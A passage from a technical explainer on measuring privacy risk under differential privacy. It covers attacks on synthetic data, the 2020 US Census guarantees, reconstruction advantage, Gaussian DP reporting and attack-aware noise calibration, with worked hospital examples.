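| Cell suppression | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 points |
| TabDDPM | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 points |
| Synthpop | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 points |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.2 points |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9% | 58.9% | 1.0 point |

TabDDPM and Synthpop revealed similar amounts about people outside the data, but TabDDPM revealed much more about people in it. For the six differentially private methods, the differences in attack success between people in the data and people outside it ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 points at the values of ε tested, and none was statistically significant. Most of the attacker's success against these methods therefore came from patterns in the population, and reconstruction advantage is designed to subtract that part.

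A small average difference can hide a few people whose records are exposed. The researchers therefore compared the 10% of people with the most unusual combinations of known attributes with everyone else. Against TabDDPM, the attack scored 3.4 times as high on the unusual people as on the rest. It also scored seven times as high on American Indian and Alaska Native people (1.1% of the data) as on White people. Few synthetic records resemble someone with a rare combination of attributes, so those that do are more likely to reflect that person's own record.

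MST spread the risk more evenly. Unusual people's score was the same as everyone else's at ε = 1 and 1.3 times as high at ε = 1,000. Cell suppression exposed unusual people 2.3 times as much overall but protected some of the smallest groups, because it removed many of their records.

### How far the plateau can be trusted

The plateau was found in experiments on six methods, and differential privacy doesn't guarantee it. Generalised randomised response has no plateau, and a synthetic data method could also lack one if it recorded more detailed statistics at larger ε. PrivBayes, one of the six, can relate each column to more of the others when ε is larger, but Golob and colleagues fixed the limit at two. They did not test neural networks trained with DP-SGD or private language models that generate tables, and they say the plateau may not hold for these.

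The results support choosing a method by attacking its output on the data at hand, since methods with equal ε differed by several points and their ranking changed between datasets. Setting ε = 1,000 may still be unsafe even though one family of attacks has stopped improving, because the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing at that value and membership attacks may still be getting stronger.

### The 2020 US Census

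The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after attacking its own 2010 tables, which it had protected by swapping some records. According to *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), the Bureau's tests put the number of vulnerable people whose race and ethnicity could be inferred at roughly 3.4 million, or 1% of the population. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) reports that the TopDown algorithm, which replaced swapping, offers better protection than the level of swapping used in 2010.

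TopDown adds noise to population counts and then adjusts them so that the totals for smaller and larger areas agree. For the 2020 redistricting data, the Bureau announced a total ε of 19.61, nearly twice the value at which reconstruction from the synthetic tables levelled off. That plateau gives little reason to think the census counts are protected at this ε, because MST discards most of the detail in a table, while the census publishes counts for individual blocks. In a block with only a few residents, exact counts could come close to listing everyone's recorded attributes, so protection depends much more on the noise.

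The figure of 19.61 also overstates how weak the guarantee is. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, found that it adds two separately converted values, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Combining the original guarantees before converting them gives ε = 17.44 at the same δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

Even the lower figure is a poor guide to the risk. The Bureau tracked privacy with ρ, which limits the Rényi divergences, and the total ρ was about 2.63. Terada and colleagues calculated how well an attacker could distinguish two neighbouring versions of the census under this ρ guarantee. They found that the guarantee was as strong as pure differential privacy with ε = 4.25 at a 1% false positive rate, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. The table converts these values to true positive rates. Its last column treats the census noise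 as ordinary Gaussian noise with the same ρ, which gives μ ≈ 2.3.

| False positive rate | Limit implied by ε = 19.61 | Limit implied by ρ = 2.63 | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nearly 100% | 70% | 49% |
| 5% | nearly 100% | 95% | 74% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 96% | 84% |

These limits still allow a powerful attack. By the reconstruction bound described earlier, an attacker who knows every other record and has a hundred equally likely candidates for the last one could identify it at most 70% of the time, or 49% under the Gaussian approximation. With ten candidates, those maximums rise to 96% and 84%. Real attackers know far less about the rest of the population, so their success could be much lower. Terada and colleagues did not measure how many records an attacker could reconstruct.

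The guarantee also has exceptions. The Bureau added no noise when it published state populations, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student halls. The limits therefore apply only to versions of the census that agree on these figures.

The ε of 19.61 covers only the redistricting data, which may be why some authors cite larger totals for the census, such as the 39.9 mentioned earlier. Other files have their own algorithms. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) describes the one for detailed race and ethnicity counts.

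*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* points out that differential privacy doesn't directly control how many correct guesses an attacker makes about census respondents, because some of those guesses rely only on population patterns.

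## Measuring attack success without counting what could be guessed anyway

Attack success rates can mislead as badly as epsilon does, because they often include correct guesses that the attacker could have made without the release. An attacker who labels everyone a member of a dataset identifies every member without learning anything. An attacker who reads in a published study that smoking causes cancer can make a good guess at a smoker's diagnosis, even if that smoker never took part in the study. The attacks on private synthetic tables in the previous section also worked almost as well on people outside the data.

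Guerra-Balboa and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They used an attack by Jayaraman and Evans that doesn't use a mechanism's output. It trains a model on 49,000 public records to predict a sensitive attribute from other facts about a person, then applies the model to 1,000 targets. The attack correctly predicted race for 81% of the targets in a census dataset and ethnicity for 73% of the patients in a Texas hospital dataset. Rates this high could be mistaken for serious leaks from a mechanism.

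The baseline can also be high because the attacker has many chances to be right. Cummings and colleagues consider an attacker who succeeds if his guess matches anyone's record in a dataset of n people. If each person has a 1/n chance of having a particular record, guessing that record succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%, even if the mechanism publishes nothing. They note that critics of the census reconstruction attacks made a similar point. Their taxonomy therefore includes a baseline attacker in every description of an attack, usually the same attacker without access to the output.

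### The critique of reconstruction robustness

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues argue that reconstruction robustness (ReRo) counts what could be guessed anyway, because it limits the attacker's total probability of success. In one test, they added Laplace noise to the total weekly working hours of about 1,000 people, each of whom works between 0 and 100 hours. They counted a guess as correct if it was within 100 hours of a person's true hours, so every guess succeeded. Measured ReRo was therefore 100% at every ε, although the output did not help the attacker.

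The bounds on ReRo use a baseline, κ, which is the success rate of the best guess from the prior alone. But the proof of the bound 1 − f(κ) assumes that the attacker has no information about the target beyond the prior and the output. An attacker who also knows which digit the target's picture shows can rule out candidates that show other digits, and can then succeed more often than κ even if the target's picture was not in the data.

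To test this, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues repeated the DP-SGD experiment of Hayes and colleagues with better-informed attackers. They trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100 steps, using every image in each step, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The target was one of eight equally likely candidates, so κ was 12.5%. One attacker knew nothing specific about the target, another knew the digit in the image, and a third had the whole image and only had to determine whether training had used it.

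The ReRo bound held for the attacker without specific knowledge but failed for the other two. For the attacker with the whole image, measured ReRo was above 60% even when ε was 4 or lower, while the bound at ε = 4 is about 41%. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar.

These violations show how easily people can apply the theorem with the wrong baseline. The theorem itself still holds, because its proof excludes such attackers. An attacker who already has the image and tosses a coin to decide whether it was in the training data will identify half of the members, so the baseline is 50%, not 12.5%. With κ = 0.5, the same formula gives a bound of 82% at ε = 4, and the violation disappears.

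### Reconstruction advantage

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose a different remedy, reconstruction advantage (RAD), which subtracts the attacker's own success in a world where the target did not take part:

RAD = Pr[success when the data include the target's record] − Pr[success when another person's record replaces it].

The replacement comes from the same population, and the attacker knows the same facts about the target in both cases. In the attacks on race and ethnicity, the two probabilities are equal, so RAD is zero. It is also zero for the attacker who declares everyone a member and for the one who accepts any guess within 100 hours. People can still be harmed when RAD is zero. For example, an insurer could raise a smoker's premium because of the published study, whether or not she took part in it.

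RAD has an upper bound that holds for every attacker, whatever he knows and whatever he counts as success. It uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference that replacing one record can make to the probability of any set of outputs. If r is the probability that two people drawn from the population have identical records, then

RAD ≤ TV · (1 − r) ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) · (1 − r).

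For a given target and state of knowledge, the attacker's success depends only on the output and his own random choices. Replacing the target's record can therefore change his probability of success by at most TV. An identical replacement changes nothing, which explains the factor 1 − r. With m equally likely records, r is 1/m.

For the DP-SGD runs, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues use TV = 2Φ(√T/(2σ)) − 1, where T is the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. With eight candidates and ε = 4, this limits RAD to about 31%. The measured RAD stayed below this bound and came close to it for the two better-informed attackers.

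However, this formula covers adding or removing a record, whereas RAD replaces one, so it does not always give a valid bound. If the two records' gradients point in opposite directions, the change can be twice as large, which raises the bound at ε = 4 to about 56%.

### The exact bound and the attack that reaches it

The total variation bound can be much too high for an attacker who knows little about the target. If the mechanism, the prior and the attacker's knowledge are all specified, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues can calculate the highest possible RAD exactly. Let π(z) be the prior probability of record z, Pr(y | z) the probability of output y if the target's record is z, and Pr(y) its average over the prior. The best attack has four steps:

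1. List the records that fit what the attacker knows about the target.
2. For each one, calculate π(z) · [Pr(y | z) − Pr(y)]. The result is positive if the output is more probable with this record than on average.
3. For each possible guess, add up these values over all the listed records that the guess would reconstruct closely enough.
4. Choose the guess with the highest total.

The maximum RAD is the sum of the highest totals over all outputs and all states of knowledge. In a membership attack, the list has only one record, so the attacker declares the target a member whenever its value is positive. Against DP-SGD, an attacker without specific knowledge uses the attack of Hayes and colleagues, provided clipping gives all the candidates' gradients the same length.

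The attack with the highest RAD may not have the highest success rate. In the earlier survey example with ε = ln 9, where 5% of people would truthfully answer yes, an attacker who guesses "no" for everyone is right 95% of the time and has a RAD of zero. An attacker who believes every report is right only 90% of the time, but he would be right 82.4% of the time using somebody else's report, so his RAD is 7.6 percentage points. He would have no advantage if the baseline were instead the best guess made without a report. Published advantages are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of baseline.

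### A worked example with Laplace noise

Suppose a hospital asks patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 and publishes the total with Laplace noise at ε = 4. One patient can change the total by at most 10, so the noise has a scale of 10/4 = 2.5. The attacker knows every other patient's score and considers the target's 11 possible scores equally likely. He subtracts the known scores from the published total and guesses the score nearest to the result.

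If the true score is between 1 and 9, he is right when the noise is smaller than 0.5 in either direction, which happens with probability 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1%. If the score is 0 or 10, noise that pushes the result off the end of the scale doesn't mislead him, and he is right 59.1% of the time. His average success rate is

(9 × 18.1% + 2 × 59.1%)/11 = 25.6%.

Without the target's record, the attacker would be right 1/11 of the time, or 9.1%, so RAD is 16.5 percentage points. The total variation bound is 78.6 points, and the bound based on ε alone is 87.6 points.

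The table compares this with three other mechanisms at ε = 4. Gaussian noise has δ = 10⁻⁵. Under generalised randomised response (GRR) and optimal unary encoding (OUE), each patient randomises her own score before sending it. The last two columns assume an attacker who already knows that the target's score is either 0 or 10.

| Mechanism | Success, any score possible | RAD (points) | Success, score is 0 or 10 | RAD (points) |
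|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRR | 84.5% | 75.4 | 91.5% | 41.5 |
| OUE | 49.5% | 40.4 | 74.1% | 24.1 |
| Laplace | 25.6% | 16.5 | 93.2% | 43.2 |
| Gaussian | 12.4% | 3.4 | 67.8% | 17.8 |

The last two rows differ partly because the Gaussian total is noisier, with about three times the typical error of the Laplace total.

The ranking of the mechanisms also depends on what the attacker knows. Laplace noise hides small differences between scores much better than large ones, so it protects better than GRR when any score is possible but slightly worse when the attacker knows the score is either 0 or 10.

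RAD can also fall when an attacker becomes more certain. Against GRR, knowing that the score is 0 or 10 raises an attacker's success rate from 84.5% to 91.5% but lowers RAD from 75.4 to 41.5 points, because this knowledge also raises the baseline from 9.1% to 50%. RAD is an average, so it can be low even when a few records are exposed completely. The mechanism described earlier that usually publishes one of 1,000 records in full would have a RAD of less than 0.1 points.

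### What noise calibration gains from RAD

A data holder can choose a maximum acceptable RAD and calculate the amount of noise needed to stay within it. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues compare this with calibrating noise by ReRo for a Laplace query with ten possible records. They report that using RAD allows much more accurate results at the same stated level of risk.

For example, suppose the limit is 20%. Under the ReRo bound, ε can be at most 0.69, and the error stays below 4.3 times the query's sensitivity with 95% probability. Under the RAD formula, ε can be 4.5, and the corresponding error is 0.66 times the sensitivity.

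Part of this gain comes from accepting more successful attacks. With ten equally likely candidates, a RAD of 20 points means a success rate of 30%, whereas a ReRo of 20% means a success rate of 20%. If both methods allow a success rate of 20%, the RAD formula gives ε = 2.1 and an error of 1.4. The drop in error from 4.3 to 1.4 is a real improvement, because it comes from using the exact properties of Laplace noise and the query. The further drop to 0.66 comes from allowing attacks to succeed 30% of the time.

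Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also calculate that 100 full-batch steps of DP-SGD require a noise multiplier of 22 to keep RAD below 10 points when there are ten candidates. The formula has the same problem with replaced records as the one above, so covering gradients that point in opposite directions requires a multiplier of about 44.

To obtain these gains, the data holder must decide which information is secret, specify what the attacker knows, and know the distribution of the data. In the experiment on working hours, the risk was lowest when the prior matched the real distribution and highest when the target was equally likely to work 0 or 100 hours. If the distribution is unknown, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues suggest assuming an even split between the two records that are easiest to tell apart. That is the more cautious choice for Laplace and Gaussian noise in the table above, but not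 for GRR or OUE, where RAD is higher if all 11 scores are possible. They add that the total variation bound is safe for any prior.

### Auditing with RAD

An auditor can also use the formulas in reverse, by attacking a mechanism, measuring RAD and calculating the implied ε. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tried this for GRR, subset selection and OUE on the location data from Porto and Beijing, with about a million attacks per estimate. Estimates from an earlier tool, LDP Auditor, could not exceed about 12.25 for GRR or subset selection, however large the true ε was. The RAD estimates were almost exact for those two mechanisms at every ε tested. They were less accurate for OUE, because its RAD levels off and very different values of ε produce nearly the same measurement.

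LDP Auditor has a ceiling on the ε it can report because it uses conservative confidence limits for the attack's success rate. The new method avoids the ceiling by using the measured success rate directly. This suits an auditor who wants a good estimate of ε, but an auditor who wants to prove that a company has broken its privacy guarantee still needs confidence limits to rule out chance.

The accuracy also depends on knowing the mechanism. In the pain score example, OUE at ε = 4 has a RAD of 40.4 points. An auditor who didn't know that the software used OUE would have to use the general formula for categorical data, which gives an ε of only 2.3.

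### Attackers who know less

Few real attackers know every record except the target's, which is what differential privacy assumes they know. Cummings and colleagues illustrate this with three plausible attackers on a dataset of about 166,000 births. Israel's Ministry of Health released the dataset in 2024, using synthetic records generated with a total ε of 9.98. A health organisation has complete records for its own patients and wants to reconstruct the rest, a chain of baby shops knows some facts about its customers and wants to infer others, and a curious individual knows only published statistics.

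The designers of the release capped ε at 10 because earlier releases had used similar values. Cummings and colleagues argue that those releases involved very different data, and that the designers would have learned more about the risk by analysing or running specific attacks.

They also prove bounds for an attacker who knows the distribution of the data but none of the records. If he tries to reconstruct a randomly chosen person's record, his probability of success is at most κe^ε. If matching any one of n people's records counts as success, the bound is nκe^ε.

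The bounds confirm that ε-DP limits such attackers too, but they are no lower for attackers who know less, since κe^ε is also the bound for an attacker who knows all the other records. At ε = 9.98, e^ε is about 21,600. For the birth data, the second bound is informative only if every combination of attributes has a probability of at most about one in 3.6 billion. This is very unlikely, because the released records have just six attributes, including the month of birth, the baby's sex and one of six gestation categories.

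Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, obtain tighter bounds by using the baseline of the specific guess. If a guess had probability p of being right before the attacker saw the output, then under ε-DP its probability of being right afterwards is at most

p·e^ε / (1 + p·(e^ε − 1)).

This bound applies the first section's limit on an attacker's change in belief to the event that his guess is right. Unlike κe^ε, it never exceeds 1. It also avoids a weakness in the ReRo baseline κ, which depends on the most common record. If half the population has the same record, κ is at least 0.5 and the ReRo bound is almost uninformative, even for an attacker who names a one-in-a-million record. At ε = 2, the new bound for that guess is about 7 in a million.

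An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the prior. A random nine-digit number has p = 10⁻⁹, so the chance of extracting it from a model is at most about 2.4% even at ε = 17. But people don't choose passwords at random. Swanberg and colleagues model nine-digit passwords as having a few very popular choices, and the most common one has a prior of about 11%. An attacker who guesses it could be up to 47% confident at ε = 2 and practically certain at ε = 17.

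Swanberg and colleagues include auxiliary knowledge in the prior. If an attacker knows some of a person's attributes, the prior for the remaining attributes is their distribution among people who share the known ones. This keeps the bound valid for well-informed attackers, unlike the ReRo bounds with a fixed κ. A data holder may want to know both how much the target's participation adds to the attacker's success, which RAD reports, and how confident the attacker can be in total, which this bound limits.

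The method also covers attacks on many people at once. Suppose an attacker makes one guess about each of 1,000 people, and each guess has a 1% chance of being right without the release. At ε = 1, the bound for each guess is 2.7%. For any number k, the attacker is no more likely to get at least k guesses right than to get at least k heads in 1,000 independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 2.7% of the time. The expected number of correct guesses is therefore at most 27, and the chance of 40 or more is below 1%. This result requires the people's records to be independent given what the attacker knows, so it may fail for relatives or housemates. With (ε, δ)-DP, the bound needs a small extra term.

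### The risk of assuming too weak an attacker

Cummings and colleagues show how a dangerous mechanism can look safe if the assumed attacker is too weak. Their mechanism publishes one person's full record if everyone else's record is all zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. If each record is a random 20-bit string, such a dataset almost never occurs, so an attacker who knows only the distribution succeeds about once in a million attempts, the same as by guessing. But if the other records really are all zeros, for example because all but one of the patients tested negative for everything, the mechanism publishes the remaining patient's full record. The mechanism is not differentially private, and a test with a fully informed attacker would show this immediately.

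Calibration can fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital wants to keep RAD below 10 points and assumes attackers consider all 11 pain scores equally likely. The Laplace formula then allows an ε of 2.3. The same noise gives a RAD of 34 points against an attacker who knows the score is either 0 or 10. Swanberg and colleagues warn that choosing a realistic attacker requires great care and the worst-case membership attack may still be the relevant risk for some releases.

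A worst-case bound such as total variation requires no such choice, because it holds for attackers with any knowledge and any goal. That includes attackers who learn more about the target years after the release, when the data holder can no longer add noise. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues themselves call worst-case calibration the only safe choice when the distribution of the data is unknown. But it makes the results less accurate. To keep RAD below 10 points against every attacker, the hospital would have to lower ε from 2.3 to about 0.21, which means adding 11 times as much noise.

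## What to report instead of a single epsilon

The usual form of a worst-case guarantee, an ε with a small δ, can rank even two Gaussian mechanisms in the wrong order. In the first section's example, a mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

### Converting two pairs to μ

The comparison becomes simple once both pairs are converted to μ, the largest change one record can cause divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the formula from the section on Laplace and Gaussian noise links the three quantities:

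δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

It cannot be rearranged to give μ, but δ rises with μ, so one can try values until δ comes out right.

| ε | Trial μ | First term | Second term | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.62 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.28 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 1.50 | 57.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 41.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 1.31 | 4.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 1.26 | 5.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.42 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.93 × 10⁻⁹ |

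The mechanism with ε = 6 therefore has μ ≈ 1.31, and the one with ε = 8 has μ ≈ 1.26. Trade-off functions of Gaussian mechanisms never cross, so the mechanism with ε = 8 is more private against every attacker. Comparing the epsilons at a common δ gives the same order. They are 6 and about 5.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and about 8.3 and 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

The difference in protection between the two mechanisms is small. At a 1% false positive rate, the best membership attack identifies about 15% of members against one and 14% against the other. A reader comparing the published epsilons would expect a much larger difference and would think the wrong mechanism was more protective.

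### Gaussian DP as a reporting standard

Gomez and colleagues propose that machine learning developers report μ instead of ε at a fixed δ. They want a measure that consists of one or two numbers, ranks guarantees correctly and describes common mechanisms accurately. A single (ε, δ) pair meets only the first requirement.

A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if its trade-off function is nowhere below that of a Gaussian mechanism with the same μ, which is f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ). For an algorithm such as DP-SGD, the calculation has three steps:

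1. Compute the trade-off function with a privacy accountant, a program that tracks the privacy loss over all the training steps. The result is a series of points (α, β) joined by straight lines.
2. For each point, calculate Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β). This is the μ of the Gaussian mechanism whose curve passes through that point. Report the largest value.
3. Check the fit by calculating the regret, which is the Δ-divergence between the true curve and the reported Gaussian one.

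Because step 2 takes the largest value, the reported curve can overstate the risk but never understate it. Older formulas for the μ of DP-SGD described the limit of infinitely many steps and could understate the risk of a real training run, so many researchers came to think that Gaussian DP is only an approximation.

Gomez and colleagues treat μ as a practically complete description when the regret is below 0.01. The reported μ then understates an attacker's lowest probability of error by less than one percentage point and overstates the highest membership advantage by at most two points.

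They tested the method on an image classifier that De and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 at (8, 10⁻⁵), with a noise multiplier of 9.4, a sampling rate of 33% and 2,000 steps. The training run has μ = 1.57 with a regret of about 0.001, compared with 0.217 for the (ε, δ) pair. At a 10% false positive rate, the pair allows a true positive rate above 99.9%, while the real limit is 61%.

The method also worked well for TopDown, the census algorithm. Under the budget allocation the Census Bureau published in August 2022, TopDown has μ = 2.702. The value of about 2.3 given earlier covered only the redistricting data. The new calculation takes a few seconds on a laptop, whereas an earlier analysis of the trade-off function took more than nine hours on 96 processors.

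As a rule of thumb for DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues say the regret stays below 0.01 if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. Many of the runs in the section on training fall outside this range, including Hayes and colleagues' 100-step experiments.

### Where μ fits badly

Randomised response is a poor match for a Gaussian mechanism. At ε = ln 9, its trade-off function has a corner at (0.1, 0.1), so step 2 gives μ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. A Gaussian mechanism with this μ allows a true positive rate of 59% at a 1% false positive rate, but randomised response allows at most 9%. The regret is about 0.05.

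Laplace noise also fits badly, and comparing mechanisms by μ can then mislead. The hospital's count has μ = 1.03 with Laplace noise at b = 1 and μ = 1 with Gaussian noise at σ = 1. Ranking by μ favours the Gaussian mechanism, although it protects much less well at low false positive rates. Readers can tell from the Laplace mechanism's regret of 0.037 that they shouldn't rely on its μ, but only if the regret is published with it.

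A reader can calculate μ from an (ε, δ) pair alone only if the mechanism is Gaussian. For example, a mechanism that publishes a person's record with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing satisfies the pair but has no finite μ, because an attacker can identify some members without any false positives. Nobody has yet worked out the full curve for some other methods, including report-noisy-max, which adds noise to several scores and publishes only the winner, and smooth sensitivity, the method for medians described earlier.

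In such cases, Gomez and colleagues advise developers to publish the tightest guarantee they have, such as a table of the trade-off function, alongside the usual ε and δ.

### One bound for three kinds of attack

Few people find μ = 1.57 easier to interpret than ε = 8. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, convert a trade-off function f into the success rate of a concrete attack:

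success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

This is the bound 1 − f(κ) from the section on training runs, which applied it only to reconstruction. The bound provably also covers attribute inference and re-identification. Re-identification here means that the attacker, who knows all the other records, produces a description that fits the target's record and none of the others. The baseline is the highest success rate the attacker could reach from his prior alone.

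The earlier proof turned a reconstruction attack into a membership test, and the same step works for any attack whose success can be scored between 0 and 1. The bound still holds after averaging over all the records the attacker considers possible, because 1 − f is concave.

As an example, suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model with μ = 1.57 and an attacker wants to know a patient's occupation. If a hundred occupations are equally common, his baseline is 1%. The calculation is

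f(0.01) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 1.57) = Φ(2.33 − 1.57) = Φ(0.76) ≈ 0.78,

so he succeeds at most 22% of the time. The same limit applies to an attacker choosing among a hundred equally likely complete records.

Kulynych and colleagues suggest taking baselines from the attackers described in guidance on medical data. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular and guesses from population frequencies, while a "journalist" first looks up public information about the target. If that information raises the journalist's baseline for guessing the patient's occupation to 10%, the limit on the journalist's success rises to 61%.

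A data holder who doesn't want to choose a baseline can report the largest possible gain across all baselines. This maximum equals the total variation distance, which also bounds reconstruction advantage (RAD). For the state-level part of the 2020 census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion from ε gives a maximum gain of more than 99 percentage points. An analysis based on Rényi divergences gives 73 points, and the new bound gives 52.

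The choice of baseline can also make a release look safer than it is. For the same census data, Kulynych and colleagues report a gain of less than 0.001 points for an attacker inferring whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But an attacker who answers "no" for everybody is already right 99.99% of the time, so he can gain at most 0.01 points. The reported gain is therefore a poor measure of the risk to people who have the disease. An attacker who has to pick one of 10,000 equally likely records has a baseline of 0.01%. On a Gaussian curve with the same 52-point maximum, he can succeed at most about 1% of the time, a hundred times his baseline.

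Kulynych and colleagues themselves warn that a data holder could understate the risk by choosing too low a baseline. They call for a transparent process in which the data holder justifies the baseline.

Tighter bounds let developers add less noise for the same stated risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and limited the gain from any attack to 15 points. Their bound required about 20% less noise than the Rényi-based one, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. The improvement is unusually large because 52% is barely above chance for two classes. A model that already worked well would probably gain less from the same reduction in noise.

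### Setting the noise by attack risk

Developers normally choose ε, find the noise that achieves it, and then work out what the guarantee means for attacks. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require choosing ε. The developer sets a limit on an attack's success, and a program searches for the least noise that meets it.

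Suppose the hospital wants to release its count with a membership advantage of at most 0.2. By the formula in the first section, this requires an ε of about 0.41. Gaussian noise with that ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ has a standard deviation σ of about 8.5. Setting the exact advantage against Gaussian noise, 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1, to 0.2 instead gives σ ≈ 2.0, less than a quarter of the noise.

In simulations of DP-SGD with 10,000 steps and a sampling rate of 0.1%, the method reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5 when the limit was on membership advantage, and by up to half when the limit was on the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. In an experiment with GPT-2, accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points at the same limit.

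In these comparisons, "the same risk" means the same proven limit. The standard method added more noise than that limit required, which gave the hospital extra protection it didn't know it had. Reducing the noise removes that protection and raises the actual risk. When σ falls from 8.5 to 2.0, the actual membership advantage against the hospital's count rises from about 0.05 to 0.2.

That surplus also protected against attacks the hospital did not consider. Without it, the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rises from 0.15% to 0.49%. The increase can be much larger for other mechanisms. Kulynych and colleagues prove that if the limit on advantage is 0.5, the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate can be 30 percentage points higher for some mechanisms than under standard calibration. A limit of 0.2 would allow a mechanism that publishes each person's full record with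 a probability of 20%.

Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1%, because an attacker's confident claims that someone is in the data usually do the most harm. But a limit of 11% at a 1% false positive rate still permits a mechanism that reveals a person's membership outright one time in ten. They advise keeping the standard calibration, with a δ far below 1/n, for mechanisms that can fail in this way, which Gaussian noise and DP-SGD cannot.

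For Gaussian noise, a limit at any one false positive rate determines μ and therefore the whole curve, so the hospital can look up how much attack success it is accepting at other rates. Two DP-SGD runs with different sampling rates can meet the same limit and still offer different protection against other attackers, as can two runs with the same (ε, δ). Kulynych and colleagues leave open which error rates a data holder should choose and whether the usual scientific threshold of 5% would satisfy data protection law.

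### The case for still reporting epsilon

Official guidance keeps ε but supplements it with other information. In their 2023 draft for NIST, Near and colleagues describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that protects people well in most cases, and say that the effect of larger values depends heavily on the situation. They also warn that two epsilons are not comparable if their deltas or protected units differ.

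The draft also recommends Gaussian DP and two definitions based on Rényi divergences for releases with many statistics. It treats (ε, δ) as a common format to which analysts can convert the others, usually at δ = 10⁻⁵. The converted ε depends on δ, so data holders should also publish the original parameters to let others repeat the conversion with a different δ. In the draft's example, a guarantee of ρ = 0.1 converts to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

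NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025. It says the changes mainly made the language more precise, and it still sees "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, the final guidelines recommend that organisations publish their parameters and protect each user's data as a whole. The summary also mentions a warning that an ε above 10 may not protect people meaningfully, especially those with unusual records.

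Many experts value ε as a shared unit. An expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a privacy label should contain, called it "a Rosetta Stone" for the different kinds of differential privacy. Any μ can be converted to an ε at a chosen δ, but the reverse conversion fails when only an (ε, δ) pair is known for a mechanism. A registry that accepted only μ would therefore have to leave some deployments out.

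Pure ε-DP also limits what even the rarest output can reveal, and no value of μ guarantees such a limit. For randomised response or the Laplace mechanism, replacing ε with μ would discard this part of the guarantee.

Terada and colleagues offer a compromise, the operationally equivalent ε that they applied to the census. It is the ε at which pure differential privacy would limit an attacker equally well at a chosen false positive rate. For a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, it is about 2.2 at a 1% false positive rate and 4.0 at 0.001%. This keeps the familiar scale and preserves the exact limit at each chosen rate, even for mechanisms that μ describes badly. However, a data holder would need to report several epsilons, and could instead pick the false positive rate that gives the lowest one.

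### A worked report for two mechanisms

Proposals for a standard format mostly agree that the privacy parameters need context. The experts in *We Need a Standard* named nine kinds of information, including the protected unit, the mechanism, its accuracy and the results of any attacks. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes a card that also has a field for quantities published without protection.

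Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of its patients who have a certain illness and is choosing between Laplace noise with b = 1.41 and Gaussian noise with σ = 2. Both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 2, so the typical error is two patients either way. Some of the report applies to both mechanisms:

- **Protected unit:** one patient, including all of her visits.
- **Neighbouring relation:** replacement of one patient's record by another. The hospital publishes its total number of patients exactly, so the guarantee cannot hide whether the dataset has one patient more or fewer.
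- **Attacker:** someone who knows every other patient's record, sees the count once, and wants to know whether the target has the illness.
- **Baseline:** the attacker's false positive rate, which is how often he would name the target if she did not have the illness.

Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1. The rest of the report differs:

| | Laplace, b = 1.41 | Gaussian, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
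| ε | 0.71 at δ = 0 | 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| μ (regret) | 0.76 (0.033) | 0.50 (0) |
| Highest true positive rate at a baseline of 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| at 1% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| at 10% | 20% | 22% |
| at 25% | 51% | 43% |
| at 50% | 75% | 69% |
| Largest gain over any baseline | 30 points | 20 points |

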